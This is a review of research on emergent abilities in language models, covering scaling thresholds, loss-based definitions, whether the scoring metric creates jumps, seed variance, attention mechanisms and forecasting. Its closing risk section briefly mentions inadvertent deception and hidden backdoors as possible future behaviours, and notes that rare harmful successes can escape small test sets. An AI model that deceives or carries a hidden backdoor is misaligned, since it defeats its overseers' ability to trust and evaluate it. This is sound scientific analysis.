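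A change in the training objective allowed a more controlled comparison. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained finished PaLM models a little further on the same data. The models continued a text from its beginning for half of this extra training and filled in missing passages of various lengths for the other half. The resulting models, called U-PaLM, could also process the prompt in both directions, much as the GPT-3 team had proposed for Word in Context.

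Tay and colleagues tested U-PaLM on 21 BIG-Bench tasks, mostly ones where PaLM had improved only at 540B. U-PaLM 540B beat PaLM 540B on 19 of them and raised the average from 64.3% to 67.7%. On some tasks, such as checking a claim against evidence, U-PaLM's scores began to rise at 62B. The 0.1% extra compute in the paper's title applies to the 540B model. The 62B model needed about 1% extra, according to the paper's compute figures.

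Most strikingly, the 8B U-PaLM outperformed PaLM 540B at following directions (the navigate task) and at recognising shapes from drawing commands. The navigate result is less impressive because PaLM 540B scored only 55.3% on that task, where guessing yes or no would score about 50%. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a fixed minimum model size.

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 175B on MMLU, an exam benchmark on which no smaller GPT-3 model had beaten chance. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on about 1 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 7.8 × 10²² FLOPs, about a quarter of GPT-3's total. The table compares this with the other cases. For T5 and U-PaLM, it counts only the original training.

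| Ability | Larger model | Smaller model | Smaller model's parameters, as share of larger | Smaller model's compute, as share of larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | FLAN 68B | T5 11B | 16% | 25% |
| 14 BIG-Bench tasks | GPT-3 175B (failed) | PaLM 62B | 35% | 92% |
| MMLU | GPT-3 175B | LLaMA 13B | 7% | 25% |
| Directions and shapes | PaLM 540B | U-PaLM 8B | 1.5% | 1.5% |

More recent small models often get abilities from larger ones. The 32B Qwen model that did well on hard arithmetic in 2025 had trained on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek R1. Developers can also shrink a model after training by storing its parameters less precisely or removing some of them. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ma and colleagues in which a compressed LLaMA-2 7B scored 55% on a set of science questions. LLaMA-3.2 1B, which takes up about as much memory but was small from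 the start, scored 45%. So a model may need more capacity to learn an ability than to keep it. In such cases, a low parameter count is a poor guide to the total compute behind the ability, because someone had to train the larger model first.

### Using loss instead of size

If data and training methods can shift a threshold, size may be the wrong measure. Wei and colleagues therefore also plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. For Gopher and Chinchilla, perplexity was so closely correlated with training compute that plotting scores against either gave similar results. Wei and colleagues expected the correlation to be weaker for other designs, such as models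 that look up documents while they predict.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this idea by training their own models with the same mix of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same architecture. They trained three models, with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens.

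Models of different sizes got about the same scores at a given loss, but on most tasks they followed separate curves when scores were plotted against compute. On eight tasks, including TriviaQA, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9) and then climbed gradually. Du and colleagues also found the threshold with continuous scores, which matters for the dispute over whether coarse scoring creates the jumps.

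They proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower pre-training loss have it. This explains why earlier researchers saw thresholds in size. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss depends on the number of parameters N:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls below η, setting L(N) = η gives the smallest model that can have it:

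N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Training on more text lowers the loss at each model size, so a smaller model can reach η. The experiments fit this account. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on MMLU, and the most compute used to train any of them was about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Du and colleagues report that all three longer-trained models began to improve at the same loss, even the 1.5B one. Its full run took 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs (6 × 1.5 billion parameters × 3 trillion tokens), whereas Wei and colleagues had found no MMLU ability in models trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs. Longer training therefore reduced the number of parameters needed far more than the compute needed.

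The value of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other model families, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Du and colleagues checked the general link between loss and scores in two open model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but couldn't use either to test the threshold. Pythia never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta hadn't released LLaMA's intermediate versions. The evidence for the threshold therefore comes from one set of models, and the experiment doesn't explain why it falls at 2.2.

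Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues as directly contradicting Du and colleagues' claim that models with equal loss perform equally well. Elhady's team trained LLaMA-2 7B further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, either alone or with 20% English mixed in. The two versions predicted the new language almost equally well, yet their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. "Contradiction" seems too strong, since Du and colleagues made their claim only for models trained on the same data. But the experiment shows that a model can lose an important ability without this showing up in its loss on one kind of text. Within 2,000 training steps, the model trained without English almost entirely lost its ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, whereas the version trained with some English kept over 94% of its original performance.

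### Are these abilities just in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, accounts for most of the reported emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models on 22 tasks and separated the effects of examples in the prompt from those of instruction tuning. Without examples, models scored only slightly above chance on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu mythology, which relies on memory, and the grammar of nonsense words, which tests formal knowledge of language.

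Lu and colleagues, as quoted by Havlík, concluded that the supposed emergent abilities "result from a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". They suggested that instruction-tuned models, which can do many tasks without examples, use in-context learning implicitly. Gopher's results on TruthfulQA fit the idea that in-context learning contributes to these abilities, since about two thirds of its jump in performance depended on having examples in the prompt.

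Havlík replies that a prompt can't be separated from the model in this way, because examples and questions are all input to the network, and whatever the model does with them is its own behaviour. That goes too far, since removing the examples while keeping the model fixed is a valid experiment. But the finding doesn't conflict with the paper's definition, because Wei and colleagues defined their first category as tasks done by few-shot prompting. If small models get the same examples and still fail, something has changed with scale, even if it is one general skill of learning from examples rather than dozens of separate abilities.

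Three of Lu's co-authors, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, tested the claim about instruction tuning more directly in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models based on LLaMA-2 and Mistral, with 7B or 13B parameters, and compared their scores without examples in the prompt to the original models' scores with examples. The two sets of scores were significantly correlated across tasks, and the instruction-tuned models solved no task that the originals couldn't solve from examples. These results support the idea that instruction tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. The correlation doesn't show that both kinds of model work the same way inside, since tasks that are well covered in the training text would be easier for both.

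Bigoulaeva and colleagues also argue that pre-training data limits what any such model can do, so concerns about existential risk are overstated. Models of 7B and 13B parameters are a weak basis for that conclusion. Berti and colleagues make a similar objection to Lu's original study, pointing to later systems such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on PhD-level science questions. Many of these systems had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which neither study tested. Their success means Lu's findings can't be used to set a limit on current models, though it doesn't refute those findings for the older ones.

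## Why do the jumps appear, and can they be predicted?

Wei and colleagues had no firm explanation for emergence in 2022, but they offered some guesses. A task that takes several reasoning steps in sequence may require a network with at least roughly as many layers as steps, because each layer works on the output of the one before. Answering factual questions from memory may require enough parameters to store the facts in compressed form.

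Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring could explain the jumps. Exact match counts an answer as right only if every token is right, so a model can get steadily closer to the answer while its score stays at zero. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

Wei et al. plotted LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks where its scores jump. On all six, loss fell with size among the smaller models even though their scores stayed close to chance, so these models were improving in some way that the scores didn't measure.

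On the three multiple-choice tasks, though, the loss on the wrong options fell as well. This happens when models' predictions become less extreme. Suppose a small model puts 99% on one of two options and is right half the time. Its average loss is 2.3 on both the correct and the wrong option. A larger model that puts 50% on each has a loss of 0.7 on both, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer. In LaMDA, the losses on the correct and wrong options diverged only at about the size where accuracy rose.

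Wei and colleagues then rescored three tasks with written answers, not all of them from the first analysis, using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE that give credit for overlap with the correct text. The jumps remained under every measure. The researchers concluded that exact-match scoring couldn't fully explain emergence, and that neither analysis showed why the jumps happen or at what scale to expect them.

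### Does the scoring create the jumps?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains much more than this. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N / c)^α, with α negative

The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−L), which rises smoothly towards 1 as L falls. A five-token answer scores under exact match only if every token is right, which has a probability of about p⁵. The expected number of wrong tokens is about 5 × (1 − p), which changes linearly with p. The table gives examples for four values of p, along with the chance that a 100-question test has no correct answers.

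| Probability of each token being right | Probability of all five being right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 | 4% |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 | almost none |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 | almost none |

Each row improves on the last by the same amount per token, but exact match barely moves at first and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the early part of the curve look flat, because a test with 100 questions can't measure a success rate of 0.2%. With 10,000 questions, the weakest model would get about 24 right. The calculation treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but they found the calculation matches the general shape of the published curves.

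They tested the idea on the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models then available from OpenAI, with 350M to 175B parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two examples in the prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that every model scored above zero even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, consistent with p⁵.

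This is good evidence that the small models could already do some arithmetic, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the large model's score. That's because there were only four models, the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't use the smaller models to forecast the largest one's score.

For models they couldn't query, Schaeffer et al. analysed published BIG-Bench results. They ranked curves by an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring models. High scores appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives one point if the model assigns the most probability to the correct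 option and zero otherwise.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most emergent tasks would too. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the other metrics showed no jumps. They also warn that, with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some jumps could arise by chance. (They put the number at about a million, but 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families make 88,000.)

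"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped, using the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options. The jumps disappeared. The paper also produced jumps in image models by changing the metric. As networks that compress and reconstruct images got larger, their average error fell smoothly, but the share of images they reconstructed to within a fixed error rose abruptly.

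Their appendix is also relevant to Wei and colleagues' rescoring, because BLEU and ROUGE can themselves exaggerate small changes. BLEU multiplies the overlap in single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so one zero makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer can score zero, because it contains no run of four words. The objection doesn't invalidate the whole test, which also used BLEURT, a measure that uses a trained network to rate how similar two texts are.

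Schaeffer and colleagues state that some reported emergent abilities "appear to be mirages" produced by the way researchers analysed the results. They don't rule out that language models can have emergent abilities.

### Replies to the scoring argument

Wei replied that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 may be closer than −2.591, any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smoother score would be very valuable if it could predict the exact-answer score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Cross-entropy loss isn't always smooth either. On phonetic transliteration, LaMDA's loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend.

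Users' need for exact answers explains why the jumps matter in practice, since a model that gets 0.2% of sums right is useless as a calculator even if its errors are shrinking. But it doesn't settle whether the model changes abruptly, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues were asking.

Du and colleagues challenged the Brier result more directly. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A is right a quarter of the time, with an error of 0, and wrong three quarters of the time, with an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, so only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing. The score can therefore halve from 1.5 to 0.75 without a model learning anything about the questions.

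Du and colleagues reinterpreted Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA graphs in this way. If the plotted scores are divided by the number of options, only the largest model beats guessing on the four tasks shown. In Du and colleagues' own models, the loss threshold for MMLU also appeared with the Brier score when they counted only scores below 0.75 as better than guessing.

The scoring argument works better for arithmetic than for multiple choice, because smaller models' partial successes in arithmetic are real. On multiple-choice tests, a smooth curve can come from models spreading their guesses better, as Wei and colleagues saw when LaMDA's loss fell on correct and wrong options together.

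### The luck of the training run

Scaling curves usually show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) did 200 runs at each size, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy generally rose gradually. On a similar counting task, performance across model sizes could jump suddenly with one seed and follow a nearly straight line with another.

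To check whether exact match had created the split, Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, and still found two groups of runs. They also found a minimum capacity for addition. One-layer models never learned the longer sums at any width, which fits Wei and colleagues' guess that some tasks need a certain number of layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the size at which a single curve jumps can be a poor guide to what a task requires.

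Training a large language model repeatedly is too expensive, so to study MMLU, researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5B models split between scores near 0% and scores of 25% (chance) or more, while the 1.5B models consistently scored around chance or above. The split was also statistically significant in the loss.

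The models near 0% were far below chance, so they weren't giving valid answers. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether models learned the answer format, and to a lesser extent their exam knowledge. Still, if results at GPT-3's scale also vary between seeds, part of a jump between two models in the original evidence could come from random variation between training runs.

### What changes inside the network?

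In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from throughout training. They used five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random seed. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned this, while all ten runs at 160M and all ten at 410M did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

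The ability appeared together with new attention patterns. A transformer's attention heads set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. To repeat a sequence, one head has to link each token to the previous one, and another has to find what followed the current token when it appeared earlier. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from the first saved version that could do a task and inserted them into the version saved just before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the performance, and the probability of the correct token rose as they replaced more. The earlier version could already do the rest of the computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

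This is stronger evidence about causes than a scaling curve can give, although the researchers chose the heads that had the largest effect on the example in question. In artificial tasks where they knew the correct pattern, they could also make models learn much faster by nudging attention towards it. On a task that required predicting patterns of 512 cells, models began learning almost immediately with the nudge, whereas none made progress in 10,000 steps without it. The Pythia tasks were elementary and the models all had fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism explains jumps on exams or word problems.

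In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) suggests that such changes are abrupt because an ability may need several parts of the network to work together, with little benefit until the last one is in place. In Pythia models, removing one necessary part left a median of 17% of the ability. If the remaining parts had still contributed their share, 50–83% would have been left. Removing a random attention head had no effect. These results support the idea that the parts depend on each other, but removing parts from a trained model doesn't directly show how the ability formed.

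### Forecasting a larger model

Researchers have made limited progress on the problem the emergence paper raised, predicting a larger model's abilities from smaller models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolated reliably. Du and colleagues' loss threshold can help estimate how much compute an ability needs, but the threshold is known only after some model has crossed it. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task can bring out an emergent ability at a smaller scale, so it may reveal an ability that ordinary prompting misses.

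Patel and colleagues' approach resembles the smoother score that Wei had asked for. They give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well the model predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step. They combine ten measures, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 possible scores.

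One test used models with 4M to 90M parameters to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a 1B model trained on each would perform. The best score for ranking them ordered more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the 1B model. Ranking by the small models' benchmark results instead took about 10,000 times more compute to reach the same accuracy. The method predicts which data will be better for a larger model, but not when a new ability will appear.

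Random seeds also make prediction harder. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a forecast for a larger model has to include both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Predicting the later stages of a training run that has already started is easier, and the results are better. Patel and colleagues used saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from its first 80,000 training steps to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much compute. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, their forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general text loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. Their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, but it avoided most of the large errors.

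All these forecasts are for one 7B model. Patel and colleagues leave open whether the curves hold across model sizes, and they didn't forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests. We also can't tell from an average error of 2.4 points on familiar benchmarks whether the method would predict an ability that had shown no sign of appearing.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested that more directly by forecasting when a sudden ability would appear. The ability was induction, which means spotting that a sequence has occurred before and copying what came next. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and they acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The models first developed an attention head that links each token to the one before it, in nearly the same order as they later acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The head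 appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, which was about 15% of the steps needed to acquire the ability. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe then fixed the forecasting rules before testing them on new runs with changed settings. The predicted intervals contained the actual time of the jump in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model, 9 of 10 with a different artificial language and 5 of 5 with a new learning rate. The learning-rate test used a revised rule, because the first version was based on a fixed delay between the early signal and the jump, and Howe had found that halving the learning rate more than doubled that delay. The revised rule predicts the time of the jump by multiplying the time of the early signal by about 1.19.

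The method also gave false alarms. In a language where the early attention head was useful for other reasons, the head appeared in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible to learn. Requiring some improvement in copying at the same time removed these false alarms. The method therefore needs a known early sign of the ability, and Howe states that most abilities of concern have none. The models were tiny, and Howe doesn't claim that the method works on frontier systems.

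### Do risks emerge in the same way?

Wei and colleagues argued that if abilities can appear without anyone training for them, risks can too. They summarised what researchers knew in 2022 about several harms and model size:

- **Bias:** Larger models did better on WinoGender, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations. On another test, BBQ, bias could increase with size when the context was ambiguous.
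- **Toxicity:** Larger models could produce more toxic continuations of a prompt, but adding examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour reduced this.
- **Memorisation:** Larger models were more likely to memorise training text, which someone might then extract. Removing duplicates from the data reduced memorisation and could also improve performance.
- **Falsehoods:** Larger GPT-3 models repeated more human misconceptions on TruthfulQA.

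None of these findings is a clear case of a harm that appeared suddenly as models grew. The only jump that Wei and colleagues cited here, Gopher's on TruthfulQA, was an improvement. They acknowledged that such risks matter whether or not they are emergent, particularly because research on emergence encourages developers to build larger models. They listed inadvertent deception, hidden backdoors and the synthesis of harmful content as behaviours that might appear only in future models, but gave no measurements of how any of them changes with model size.

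Unpredictability matters for safety because developers often have to decide on precautions before they know what a model can do. If a dangerous ability stays at zero in every smaller model, testing those models gives no warning. Schaeffer and colleagues gave this as a reason to find out whether the jumps are real. Their point about small test sets also applies here. A model that succeeds at a harmful task 0.24% of the time will probably score zero on 100 trials, but someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.
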